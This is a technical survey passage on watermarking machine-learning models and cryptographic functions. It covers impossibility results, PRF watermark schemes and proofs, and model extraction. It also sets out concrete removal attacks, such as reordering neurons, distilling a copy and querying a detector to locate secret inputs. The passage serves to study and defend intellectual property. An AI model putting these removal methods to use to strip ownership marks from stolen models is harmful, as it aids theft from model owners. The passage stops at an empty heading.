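Neural networks are open to an attack like the seven-pixel shift, in which an attacker reorders the neurons in a hidden layer and rearranges their connections to match. The network still computes the same function, but many of its weights are in different positions. A detector that multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix, like that of Uchida and colleagues, could then use the wrong weights. The owner can undo the reordering by matching the neurons to those in a stored copy of the marked model, much as an image detector can realign a picture with its original.

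Comparing marked and unmarked copies is less useful against model watermarks, because a thief who already has the unmarked model has no watermark to remove. A music pirate with one unmarked song still wants the others. An attacker could still imitate the contest winners by training small models, marking them with the published algorithm and studying the changes. How much the attacker learns about a stolen model this way depends on how much the effect of marking varies with the key.

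The biggest difference is that a model can be retrained, whereas no amount of computing will produce a new, unmarked recording of the same musical performance. A music pirate therefore has to start from the marked file and stay close to it. A model thief doesn't have to, so in this respect the model's owner has a harder problem than SDMI had.

In other respects, a model's owner may be better off than a song's owner. A pirate can judge a damaged song by listening to it, whereas someone who damages a model needs test data to measure the harm and perhaps a lot of training to repair it. The model's owner can also collect more evidence. Petitcolas and colleagues doubted that music could reliably carry the 20 hidden bits per second that the recording industry wanted, because a recording has limited room for a signal that must survive distortion. A model has many more places to hide a signal, and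 an owner with a large trigger set can keep querying the model.

Generated images fall between songs and models. The contest and the MarkNull experiments mostly scored attacks by how closely the result resembled the marked picture. But many users would accept a different picture of equal quality, just as the student in Zhang and colleagues' example would accept a different essay. These users have more ways to remove a mark than the contestants had.

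## Watermarking programs: what is impossible and what works for cryptographic functions

Music and image watermarks fail against changes their designers did not foresee. For some computer programs, cryptographers have designed watermarks that provably survive every efficient attack, even an unforeseen one. This work grew out of an impossibility result about watermarks that do not change a program's behaviour.

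### Why a lasting mark must change some outputs

In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, studied obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it does the same job but nobody can make sense of its code. Ideally, having the obfuscated code would be no more useful than having a sealed box that runs it. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and they proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator $O$ meets it if, for any two programs $C_1$ and $C_2$ that have the same size $k$ and compute the same function, every efficient algorithm $A$ satisfies

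$$\big|\Pr[A(O(C_1)) = 1] - \Pr[A(O(C_2)) = 1]\big| \le \alpha(k),$$

where $\alpha$ is negligible. Obfuscation therefore hides any difference in how two programs are written, provided that they give the same output on every input. With unlimited time this is easy to do. The obfuscator goes through all programs of size $k$ in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the right function, so two equivalent programs turn into the same file. An efficient version is much harder to build, and the first candidate appeared only in 2013.

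Suppose that an owner's marking algorithm leaves a program's function exactly as it was. An attacker can then remove the mark by obfuscating the marked program, for the following reason:

1. Take the original program and add useless instructions until it is as long as the marked one.
2. The two programs now have the same size and compute the same function, so no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
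3. The detector almost never finds a mark in the obfuscated version of the padded original, because nobody marked that program and the false positive rate is negligible.
4. If the detector often found the mark in the obfuscated version of the marked program, it would tell the two versions apart, which contradicts step 2.

The argument needs just one technical condition, that the length of a marked program depends only on the lengths of the marking algorithm's inputs. If efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the argument rules out even a very weak kind of watermark. Barak and colleagues required only that, for each attacker, there be some program and some message on which the attacker fails with noticeable probability.

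In a neural network, one such mark would be a message hidden in the order of a layer's neurons. The order of 256 neurons can encode about 1,684 bits, but an attacker can erase them all by reordering the neurons, without using obfuscation. The theorem shows that obfuscation can remove any mark that leaves the function unchanged, however the owner hides it. This is more of a limit on what owners can prove than a practical attack, because obfuscating a large network would make it too slow for a thief to use.

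Barak and colleagues also proved an impossibility result that does not depend on obfuscators. They considered schemes that mark any program without changing its function, except where an attacker could reconstruct the function by running the program on chosen inputs. Their counterexample is a family of programs. Someone who can only run one of these programs learns almost nothing about it, but anyone with the code of an equivalent program can recover the original source code. An attacker with a marked version can therefore recover the unmarked original. The programs are contrived, but they show that no scheme of this kind can work for every program.

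Both results assume that marking preserves the function exactly. Barak and colleagues pointed out that an owner might avoid these limits by changing the output at one random input and then obfuscating the program to hide the change. Cryptographers took about fifteen years to turn this suggestion into a scheme with a proof.

### How to mark a pseudorandom function

*Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first watermark for programs that withstands arbitrary removal strategies. Security proofs for earlier schemes assumed limits on how an attacker could modify the program, and an attacker could defeat those schemes by obfuscating the program. The new scheme marks programs that compute a pseudorandom function $F(k, x)$, where $k$ is a secret key and $x$ is the input. For example, a television decoder might run such a program to produce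 the values that unscramble a broadcast, and the broadcaster would want to trace a leaked copy to the customer who leaked it.

The scheme works for any puncturable PRF. The owner of such a PRF can produce a punctured key $k\{x^*\}$, which computes the function correctly on every input except $x^*$. The missing value $F(k, x^*)$ looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

A standard way to build such a function uses a binary tree. The key is a random seed at the root, and a public algorithm stretches each seed into two new ones, a left child and a right child. To compute $F(k, x)$, the evaluator starts at the root and reads the bits of $x$ in order, going left for 0 and right for 1. The seed at the end of the path is the output. To puncture the key at $x^*$, the owner deletes the root seed and hands over the sibling of each node below the root on the path to $x^*$, which makes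 128 seeds for 128-bit inputs. These seeds are enough to compute every other output, but they don't help compute the one at $x^*$.

Kim and Wu outline the scheme in *Watermarking Cryptographic Functionalities from Standard Lattice Assumptions* (2017), omitting many technicalities. The owner keeps a list of secret inputs $h_1, \dots, h_d$. To mark a program that computes $F(k, \cdot)$, the owner evaluates it on these inputs and uses the outputs to derive a special input $x^*$ and a special output $y^*$, both of which look random. The marked program outputs $y^*$ on $x^*$ and $F(k, x)$ on every other input $x$, and the owner obfuscates it before handing it over. An honest user who runs it on random 128-bit inputs has a $2^{-128}$ chance of hitting $x^*$ on each run.

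To test a suspect program, the detector runs it on $h_1, \dots, h_d$, derives $x^*$ and $y^*$ from the answers, and checks whether the program outputs $y^*$ on $x^*$. Because the answers on the secret inputs identify the function, the owner does not need to record each program's special input.

The attacker's difficulty is that the obfuscated program gives away nothing about $x^*$. The proof turns an unmarked program into a marked one by small steps, none of which an efficient attacker can notice. In outline:

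1. Begin with an obfuscated unmarked program. It contains $k$ and has no connection with $x^*$.
2. Replace $k$ with the punctured key $k\{x^*\}$ and store the correct value $F(k, x^*)$ separately. The program still computes the same function, so obfuscation hides the replacement.
3. Replace the stored value with a random $y^*$. Nobody who has only the punctured key can tell the two values apart.
4. Put the full key back but keep $y^*$ as the output on $x^*$. The function stays as it was after step 3, so obfuscation again hides the replacement. This is the marked program.

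Suppose the attacker returns a program that agrees with the one they received on 90% of inputs. If they received the unmarked program of step 1, $x^*$ is a random input, so the two programs agree on it with probability 90%. The probability must be almost the same if they received the marked program. Otherwise, someone who knew $x^*$ could use the attacker to tell the marked program from the unmarked one. The attacker therefore cannot target $x^*$, and changes the output there with probability only about 10%.

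### How much of the function the attacker may destroy

With a single special input, an attacker who changes 10% of the outputs erases the mark at least 10% of the time. An owner can make the mark harder to erase by using many special inputs and taking a majority vote. If an attacker changes 40% of outputs and the detector checks 1,000 special inputs, about 600 should survive, and the chance that half or fewer survive is less than one in a billion.

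The share of outputs the attacker must preserve depends on whether the mark carries a message, such as a customer's name. Without a message, the mark of Cohen and colleagues survives if the attacker's program is correct on at least a fraction of inputs equal to one over some polynomial in the security parameter. With a message, the program must agree with the marked one on slightly more than half of all inputs for the mark to survive. Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions* (2018), note that Cohen and colleagues also proved that this limit is essentially the best possible.

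A detector can reliably recover a message only from a program that agrees with the marked one on more than half of all inputs. Suppose an attacker has one program marked "Alice" and another, for a different key, marked "Bob", and combines them into a program that answers like Alice's on a random half of all inputs and like Bob's on the rest. If agreement on half of the inputs were enough, the detector would have to output "Alice" when the attacker started from Alice's program and "Bob" when they started from Bob's. The combined program looks the same in both cases, so the detector must be wrong in at least one of them.

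Marking a program in this scheme requires a secret key, but anyone, including the attacker, can run the detector. The attacker can also choose other programs for the owner to mark. The proof depends heavily on indistinguishability obfuscation, the same tool that makes function-preserving marks impossible.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that some functions cannot carry a lasting mark. One large group consists of functions that an attacker can learn from their inputs and outputs, since the attacker can then write a new program without the mark. More surprisingly, some PRFs cannot carry a lasting mark either, even though nobody can learn a PRF in this way. These PRFs resemble the contrived programs of Barak and colleagues. As Aaronson and colleagues explain, an attacker can recover the original program from any working version of it, even one that makes some errors. The attacker can therefore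 remove the mark even if marking the program changes a few of its outputs.

Puncturable PRFs do not have this weakness. A punctured key gives a working version of the function that fails only at $x^*$. If $k$ could be recovered from the punctured key, its holder could compute the missing value $F(k, x^*)$, which the definition of a puncturable PRF rules out.

### Schemes that do without obfuscation

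Kim and Wu removed the need for obfuscation. Their scheme relies mainly on the assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Cryptographers have studied it for much longer than they have studied any obfuscator.

Kim and Wu wanted to give the customer a punctured key instead of an obfuscated program. The tree construction is unsuitable because the seeds in the punctured key reveal which path is missing. Other PRFs hide the punctured input, but they hide it from the owner too, since the output there looks random to everyone. Kim and Wu therefore designed a translucent PRF. Evaluating a punctured key at the punctured input gives an output in a secret set that contains only a tiny share of all possible outputs. The owner can recognise members of this set with a testing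 key, but to anyone else they look like ordinary outputs. To embed a message of $t$ bits, the owner derives two inputs for each bit and punctures the key at one of them, depending on the bit's value.

This scheme gives weaker protection than the one based on obfuscation. Its guarantee covers only attackers who change a negligible share of the outputs. Quach and colleagues also note that an attacker who can query the detector can break it completely. For example, the attacker can search for the owner's secret inputs by treating inputs as numbers, scrambling the program's outputs on every input below some threshold, and checking whether the detector still finds the mark. If it does not, at least one secret input probably lies below the threshold. By halving the range each time, the attacker can find the lowest secret input in about 128 queries when inputs have 128 bits. Changing the output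 at that input removes the mark. If the input is one of $h_1, \dots, h_d$, the same change removes the mark from every program the owner has marked.

Quach and colleagues designed a scheme that withstands such queries and uses only fairly ordinary tools. In a simplified version, each key contains a puncturable PRF key $s$ and a random input $z$. The function has two outputs:

$$F_k(x) = \big(f_s(x),\ c\big), \qquad c = \mathrm{Enc}\big(f_s(z),\, z\big),$$

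where $f_s$ is the puncturable PRF and Enc is a public-key encryption algorithm whose decryption key belongs to the watermarking authority. Every program in the family, marked or unmarked, thus outputs an encrypted note that contains $z$ and the correct answer on $z$. To mark a program, the owner punctures $s$ at $z$ and leaves the note as it is. The detector runs the suspect program on random inputs, decrypts the notes it finds, and then runs the program on $z$. If the answer is wrong, the program is marked.

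An attacker gains little by locating $z$ in this scheme. To remove the mark while keeping the notes, they would have to supply the correct value of $f_s(z)$, which the punctured key does not reveal. They can test guesses by querying the detector, but there are far too many possible values to try. They could corrupt the notes instead, but the detector needs only one intact note. If the attacker leaves 1% of the outputs intact and the detector tries 2,000 random inputs, the chance that it misses every intact output is about two in a billion.

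The simplified function is not pseudorandom because it outputs the same note every time, so the full scheme re-encrypts the note differently for each input. Anyone can mark a program. The security proof can rely on LWE, the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or several other standard assumptions. A version that carries a message needs LWE and remains secure even if an attacker changes just under half of the outputs.

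In return, customers have to trust the watermarking authority. Its secret key lets it distinguish every function in the family from a random one, including unmarked functions. Quach and colleagues consider this acceptable because the authority must already be trustworthy for others to rely on its verdicts. That is reasonable for a court, but less so for a vendor whose customers use the function to encrypt their own data.

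### Attackers with several copies

If an owner marks each customer's copy differently to trace leaks, two customers can corrupt the parts of the marks that differ without finding the altered inputs. They can write a program that runs both copies and returns a random value whenever the two disagree, which leaves nearly every output intact.

The early schemes were all vulnerable to such collusion, but cryptographers later built collusion-resistant schemes for PRFs and other functions. Collusion resistance usually means that the detector can still extract the mark of at least one of the colluding customers. For decryption programs, this is an older problem known as traitor tracing.

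*Watermarking Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives* (Goyal, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended watermarks from PRFs to programs that sign or decrypt messages. Removal is harder to define for signing programs. A message can have many valid signatures, so an attacker might write a program that never outputs the same signature as the marked program but is just as useful. A guarantee limited to programs that agree with the original on most inputs would not cover the attacker's program. The definition therefore has to consider whether that program produces valid signatures.

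### Quantum attackers

An attacker with a quantum computer could return a program in the form of a quantum state. Every detector described so far runs the suspect program many times, but measuring a quantum state can change it irreversibly, so the program might stop working after the first test, before the detector has read the whole message. Kitagawa and Nishimaki (2022) point out in *Watermarking PRFs against Quantum Adversaries* that replacing the components of an older scheme with quantum-safe ones does not solve this problem.

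Kitagawa and Nishimaki count a program as working if it can tell outputs of the PRF from random values noticeably more than half the time. The usual way to read a message is to give the program two kinds of test for each bit and see which kind it passes. Since the program can generally tell the two kinds apart, one of them may damage it. Kitagawa and Nishimaki instead use tests that the program can't tell apart from ordinary questions about the PRF. The message bit determines whether the detector scores the answers normally or in reverse. A program that is right 70% of the time will score about 70% if the bit is 0 and about 30% if it is 1. Either score reveals the bit, and the program still works well enough for the next test.

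One of the two schemes relies on learning with errors (LWE) and keeps the detector's key secret. The other has a public detector but also requires indistinguishability obfuscation.

Watermarks can also make copies of a quantum program detectable. Aaronson and colleagues mark a program with the serial number of a quantum banknote, a quantum state that anyone can check but nobody can copy, and sell the two together. To make two copies that both pass inspection, a pirate would have to copy the banknote or change the mark in a working program.

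### From functions to larger programs

A PRF is rarely useful by itself, so Liu and Zhandry (2024), in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, ask when marking the components of a cryptographic system also protects the whole system. For example, a simple encryption scheme sends a message $m$ as the pair $(r,\ F(k, r) \oplus m)$, where $r$ is random and $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR. Its security proof shows how to turn any program that breaks the encryption into one that distinguishes $F$ from a random function. If the owner has marked $F$, the detector can apply the same conversion to a pirate's decryption program and extract the mark from the result.

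This works only for some security proofs. The conversion must not depend on what a pirate did with the marked key before writing the pirate program, because the owner cannot see that. Many proofs for signature schemes fail this condition because they require checking that a forged signature is on a message the attacker has not already had signed. When the condition holds, public detection and protection against collusion carry over from the components to the whole.

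Liu and Zhandry also point out that, for all the PRF watermarks, the guarantee applies only to programs that work on random inputs. An attacker who needs the function on only a thousand known inputs can run the marked program on each of them and save the answers in an unmarked table. This matters little for encryption, because the scheme above picks a new random $r$ for every message.

### Why this does not work directly for neural networks

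According to Liu and Zhandry, provable watermarks for programs still cover only cryptographic tasks. Quach and colleagues give the main reason, which is that marking makes sense for unlearnable functions and not for something like tax preparation software. The past outputs of a pseudorandom function (PRF) give no usable information about its next one, so a pirate has to start from the marked program. But an algorithm has already learned a classifier's task from examples, so another algorithm can learn it without the marked program.

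The guarantees also depend on a PRF having exactly one correct output for each input. Two unrelated PRFs with 128-bit outputs almost never agree, so a program that matches a marked one on 60% of inputs must derive from it. Two classifiers that are each 94% accurate agree on at least 88% of inputs, even if different people trained them on different data. A detector that flagged every classifier that agrees with the marked one on more than half of inputs would therefore flag nearly every accurate classifier for the same task. The owner would have to set the threshold above the level of agreement between independent models, and an attacker could then evade detection by returning a model that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. Language models are even further from having one correct output per input, since many different continuations of a text may be equally good.

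Altered outputs are also harder to hide in a classifier than in a PRF. To someone without the key, all possible outputs of a PRF look equally plausible, so a wrong one does not stand out. If a marked classifier labels a picture of a cat as an automobile, anyone can see the mistake, and an attacker can use a second, mediocre classifier to detect and overrule such implausible labels. If the owner uses abstract images as triggers, the attacker can look for inputs that do not resemble ordinary photographs.

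The owner also cannot solve the problem by attaching a marked PRF to a network. The proof would apply to the PRF, but an attacker with the code could delete the PRF and keep the network, unless the owner had found a way to obfuscate the two together.

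## Why a learnable model can be replaced by an unmarked one

A classifier or language model, unlike a pseudorandom function, can be learned from examples, so a thief can train a replacement. If the thief's examples include none of the owner's secret inputs, the new model won't learn the prearranged answers to them, and the owner's test won't detect a watermark.

This argument has four premises:

- The attacker has enough ordinary inputs.
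- The attacker can get labels for them, either from people or by querying the marked model (an attack called model extraction).
- The attacker has enough compute to train a model of the required quality.
- The marked model's answers on ordinary inputs do not reveal the mark.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) illustrates the fourth premise with a small network that classifies points whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The owner also trains it to output 1 whenever the second coordinate is −1. An attacker who queries only ordinary points never sends a −1, so the attacker's copy does not learn this rule, even though the marked network uses the same neuron for the mark and the ordinary task.

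### How much an attacker has to learn

The VC dimension of a class of functions measures its richness. It is the largest number $d$ of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. In the worst case, training a classifier to error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose a share $4\varepsilon$ of all inputs is spread evenly over $d$ unrelated cases, each with its own yes-or-no label, and every other input is the same easy case. An attacker who can take only $d/100$ steps sees the labels of at most 1% of the cases and has to guess the rest. This gives an error of almost $2\varepsilon$, about twice the target, so the attacker cannot replace the model. An attacker with $d/\varepsilon$ examples can replace it, because they see each case four times on average and miss only about 2% of the cases, which reduces the error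 to about $0.04\varepsilon$.

Głuch and colleagues build this dependence on resources into their definition of a watermark. They measure resources by circuit size, the number of elementary logic operations that a party can use, including those for training. In their game, the owner trains a classifier $f$ and prepares a list of queries. The attacker receives $f$, with all its weights, and the queries, and has to answer them. The mark consists of the mistakes that $f$ makes on these queries, and the attacker removes it by answering with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$. A watermark for an owner of size $S_A$ and attackers of size $S_B$ has to meet four conditions:

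1. The classifier $f$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on ordinary inputs.
2. Some circuit of size $S_A$ answers the queries with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$.
3. No circuit of size $S_B$ does so.
4. No circuit of size $S_B$ can tell the queries from ordinary inputs.

The second condition protects innocent people by requiring that someone who trained their own model with the same resources as the owner can pass as unmarked. But a thief with those resources could train such a model too, so the second and third conditions can both hold only if $S_B$ is smaller than $S_A$. Adi and colleagues had to add a time limit to exclude retraining, whereas this definition cannot be met without one.

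### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Some tasks may have no watermark even against much smaller attackers. Głuch and colleagues prove that, for every classification task that a small enough circuit can learn, at least one of three things exists:

- **A watermark.** An owner of size $S$ can make one that resists attackers of size below roughly $\sqrt{S}/\log S$.
- **An adversarial defence.** A circuit of size about $S$ can train a classifier and then handle any queries from an opponent of size below roughly $\sqrt{S}/\log S$. It either answers them with an error of at most $7\varepsilon$ or recognises that someone is testing it.
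- **A transferable attack.** A circuit of size $S$ can produce queries that look ordinary but that every circuit of size $S$ tends to answer badly.

A transferable attack is useless for showing ownership, because an innocent person's model would fail the queries too.

The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner and a remover, each of whom picks a circuit, possibly at random. The remover receives either the owner's queries or ordinary inputs. It does well if it answers the owner's queries correctly or recognises them, without flagging ordinary inputs. If the best remover usually wins, its strategy yields a defence. Otherwise, the owner's best strategy produces queries that small circuits can neither answer correctly nor reliably recognise. These queries form a watermark if some circuit of size $S$ can answer them, and a transferable attack if none can. The square root appears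 because the best strategy may be a random choice among many circuits, and the size of a single circuit containing them all is roughly the square of theirs.

The guarantee for owners is weak. Ignoring constants, an owner with a trillion operations is protected only against attackers with a few tens of thousands of operations. Even those attackers may succeed up to 19 times in 24, compared with at least 21 in 24 for the best circuit of the owner's size. Adi and colleagues' definition requires the attacker's chance of success to be negligible. The theorem also does not identify which of the three options applies to a given task.

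For one family of tasks with VC dimension $d$, Głuch and colleagues construct an explicit watermark. The owner's circuit has size on the order of $d/\varepsilon$, and the attacker's has size at most $d/100$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the owner's circuit is about 10,000 times as large as the attacker's, ignoring constants.

The inputs are the numbers from 1 to $100d^2$, and exactly $d$ of them are positive. The owner collects labelled examples, picks some of the positive ones as triggers, and trains $f$ to label them negative. The owner then tosses a coin and sends the attacker either the triggers or equally many random inputs. Without the coin toss, an attacker who knew the scheme could reverse all of $f$'s labels. An attacker with $d/100$ examples has almost certainly not seen any of the triggers, so they cannot tell which list they received. According to the proof, they succeed at most 56%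 of the time.

This example does not work quite as intended. A classifier that calls every input negative is wrong on only one input in $100d$, far below $\varepsilon$, so the small attacker can learn an accurate classifier, contrary to the explanation Głuch and colleagues give. The attacker lacks only the labels of a few rare inputs. An attacker of the owner's size may lack them too, since $d/\varepsilon$ examples cover only a tiny share of the $100d^2$ inputs. A freshly trained model would then probably call the triggers negative, just as $f$ does, and an innocent person would fail the test. The published proof does not account for this because it treats the triggers as random inputs, although all of them are positive. The proof can probably be repaired when $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/\sqrt{d}$, because the larger attacker's examples are then likely to include a trigger and reveal the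 test.

A larger attacker has another option. Głuch and colleagues show that, for any class of functions whose VC dimension grows only polynomially with input length, a polynomial-size defence works even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The defence compares the queries with fresh ordinary examples and raises an alarm if too many look out of place. This rules out transferable attacks on such tasks once the defender has enough compute.

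### Why transferable attacks need cryptography

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues construct an easy classification task and encrypt half of its inputs. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two labels. The encryption is fully homomorphic, so anyone can compute on the encrypted points without decrypting them.

The person making the queries learns roughly where the line is from about $1/\varepsilon$ unencrypted examples, picks a point very close to it and encrypts that point. To label such points reliably, the person answering has to locate the line much more precisely, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, that means about 10,000 examples instead of 100. The person answering also cannot tell that the query is unusual, because an encrypted point near the line looks like any other encrypted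 point.

Głuch and colleagues also prove a converse, that any task with a transferable attack gives two kinds of input, ordinary ones and attack queries, that no efficient observer can tell apart. The two kinds must still be very different, since a trained model does well on ordinary inputs and badly on attack queries. A pair of distributions like this is normally enough to build a pseudorandom generator, but that does not follow automatically here because producing the inputs may require labelled examples of the task. Still, the result suggests that transferable attacks exist only for tasks with some cryptographic hardness, which is also present in the unlearnable functions that can carry lasting watermarks.

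The three-way theorem covers only classification. Its proof does not extend to generative models, because producing a good answer and recognising one may differ greatly in difficulty.

### Removal by extraction in practice

By 2019, researchers had used extraction to remove trigger sets from image classifiers, though these were tiny by current standards. Shafieinejad and colleagues reasoned that a network learns trigger images as outliers, so training a student on ordinary images would not teach it to copy them. They tested trigger images with an added logo or text, others with a fixed noise pattern, and the abstract images of Adi and colleagues.

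The experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) split the training images evenly between owner and attacker. The attacker labeled each image with the marked model's top prediction instead of the true label, then trained a network of the same design from random weights. The experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, tested only abstract images and let the two sides share training images, because splitting them would have lowered accuracy by about 10%.

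| Task | Drop in accuracy | Trigger labels kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2–0.3% | 8.5–9.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4–3.7% | 3.4–20% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |

The 20% figure comes from abstract images on CIFAR-10. With 100 triggers, an unmarked model would match 20 or more about once in 500 tries, so an owner might have some evidence left, though far too little to pass Adi and colleagues' test. The replacement was also slightly less accurate than the original on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result is less informative about a thief who has to find their own images.

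A faster attack requires access to the model's weights. It penalises large weights in the marked network until the triggers stop working, then restores the lost accuracy by training on images labelled by the original marked model. On CIFAR-100, this took 10 minutes, compared with 177 for extraction and 203 for the owner's training.

Extraction still defeats many trigger-set watermarks. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) describes extracted copies of several kinds of classifier, including ordinary neural networks, on four datasets. The copies remained competitive in accuracy, but in every configuration they matched the trigger set only at chance level.

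Other designs try to make the fourth premise false by tying the triggers to features that the model needs for its ordinary task. Ngo and colleagues extracted a ResNet image classifier marked with one such scheme, from *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*. The copy kept between 65% and 69% of the trigger labels for three of four kinds of trigger, but only 8.5% for the fourth. With Adi and colleagues' scheme, the copy kept between 0% and 19.5%. *T2S* simulates a thief's copy during marking and adjusts the original until the copy also learns the triggers. Such designs can make extraction riskier for the thief, but they do nothing against an attacker who gets labels from people instead of from the marked model.

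### When the copy inherits the mark

Exact copying also preserves a trigger set. Cryptanalytic extraction aims to recover a network's parameters from its answers. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines a successful extraction as one that produces a network with the same output as the original on every input. Those inputs include the triggers, so a perfect copy gives the prearranged wrong answers.

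The attack is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the boundary between two predicted classes can bend where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker uses queries to find these bends and calculates the neuron's weights from the change in slope, one layer at a time. The recovered weights may differ from the originals in neuron order and scale, since these can change without changing the function. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function the same. A watermark read directly from the weights may therefore be lost even when the copy still responds to the trigger set as the original did.

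Exact recovery is still far from practical for realistic networks. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Even with access to gradients, hidden activations and some of the true parameters, their copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. Agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9% on two small artificial networks, but the researchers note that matching predictions do not prove matching parameters. A copy could agree on 99.9% of ordinary inputs and still fail to reproduce the watermark's response to any trigger. A thief who wants to remove the watermark has no reason to aim for an exact copy.

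Text watermarks are a more practical exception because their signal is present throughout the ordinary outputs used to train a student. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 watermarked maths solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter model. The student's score on a maths test rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, depending on the watermark, while a student trained on unmarked text reached 75.5%. For the TextSeal watermark, the probability of such a strong signal arising by chance was below $10^{-109}$. However, the detection test requires the student's weights and the text used to train it.

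Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. The owner computes how training on those answers would change the weights of a small, fixed model, then does the same for text that the original model produces with the true key and with 999 decoy keys. The owner also removes the changes that unmarked models have in common. An unmarked suspect has a one in 1,000 chance of matching the true key's changes better than those of any decoy.

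In tests on 1,200 student models, this method detected 79% when the watermark used one preceding token to choose the next, and 45% when it used three. An older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Many of the students that went undetected had failed to learn the maths.

An attacker can still weaken the evidence. With a three-token watermark, detection fell to chance when at most 10% of the training examples were marked, and exceeded 90% when at least 75% were. The unmarked examples came from the same teacher, which would be hard for a real thief to arrange. Adding text from elsewhere instead would probably also reduce what the student learns from the teacher. Further training on clean examples made the mark harder to detect from answers, although a test with access to the weights still found it. The owner also has to test a skill the student learned from marked text, because students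 that had learned maths this way showed almost no sign of the watermark when Chang and colleagues tested them on code.

The mark can also pass to a student when the thief has stolen the original model's weights. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the thief uses the output of a stolen text-watermarked model to train a model of a different design. The owner's detector flagged about 80% of the new model's texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from a student of the unmarked model. Withholding the teacher's text may not prevent transfer. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student picked up a mark from numerical scores alone, though targeted removal weakened it.

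### Whether the premises hold for frontier models

Few attackers have the data and compute to train a model as good as the best proprietary ones, so the first and third premises usually fail for a replacement trained from scratch. The VC dimension gives no useful estimate of how much data and compute an attacker would need. Głuch and colleagues acknowledge that standard learning bounds are ineffective for large neural networks because their function classes are so rich.

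Labels are easier to get. Chang and colleagues describe imitation through paid access as a major threat to companies that sell reasoning models. The imitator can start from an existing open model and teach it only what it lacks, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. However, the experiments by Chang and colleagues transferred mathematical reasoning to student models with at most 8.2 billion parameters, which is much less than replacing a frontier model across everything it can do. If the provider watermarks its text, as Anthropic does, the fourth premise may fail as well.

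Learnability therefore rules out a watermark that survives every efficient attacker, but most thieves could not train a replacement for a frontier model from scratch. A thief who has stolen the weights does not need to, because they can start from those weights and try to change them just enough to remove the watermark.

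## Watermarks certified against small changes to the weights

An owner can prove that a watermark survives changes to the model's weights, provided the changes are small enough. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) limits the attacker only by the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Within that limit, the attacker may know everything, including the trigger set, and may use unlimited data and compute. Wurm thinks an attacker who makes small changes to the weights is more realistic than one who may substitute any small network.

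### How noise produces a guarantee

Finding the most damaging change of a given length is very hard for a large network. Bansal and colleagues mention an earlier method for computing the smallest change that removes a watermark, but its inventors could apply it only to a network with 150 hidden neurons.

Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the detector. The owner adds random Gaussian noise to every weight of the suspect network and measures the noisy copy's trigger accuracy, which is how often it gives the prearranged trigger labels. The owner repeats this thousands of times and takes the median, called the smoothed accuracy, as the test result. The noise here is part of the test, whereas in the scheme of Christ and colleagues, secret Gaussian noise in the weights is the watermark. The test requires access to the suspect network's weights, while an ordinary trigger test requires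 only the network's answers.

Let $w$ be the marked weights, $a(w)$ their trigger accuracy, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $w$ have a trigger accuracy below $t$. An attacker who adds a change $\delta$ of length $r$ to the weights shifts the centre of the noisy copies from $w$ to $w + \delta$, and wants as many of the new copies as possible to have a trigger accuracy below $t$.

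In the worst case, the weights with poor trigger accuracy all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of $\delta$, because moving the cloud that way increases their share the most. Only the noise along that one direction then matters, so the calculation involves a single bell curve. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, the share of poor copies after the change is at most

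$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is at most one half when $p \le \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, in which case the median is still at least $t$. The owner can therefore calculate a guarantee from the marked network alone, using a lower quantile of its noisy trigger accuracies.

For example, take $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 1$, so that $\Phi(-1) \approx 15.9\%$. The owner makes 10,000 noisy copies, sorts them by trigger accuracy, and reads off the accuracy of roughly the 1,587th from the bottom (in practice a slightly lower one, to allow for sampling error). For one of Bansal and colleagues' networks, this accuracy was 51%, so the network's smoothed accuracy is at least 51% after any change shorter than 1. For $r = 1.2$, the owner uses about the 1,151st copy, and the guarantee falls to 5%.

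The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. The networks were ResNet-18 image classifiers with about 11 million weights, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each weight has a total length of about 3,300. But the proof depends only on the noise's component along the attacker's direction, which is typically about 1. The noisy copies don't have to classify ordinary images well, since the test uses only their answers to the triggers.

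### The certified radii

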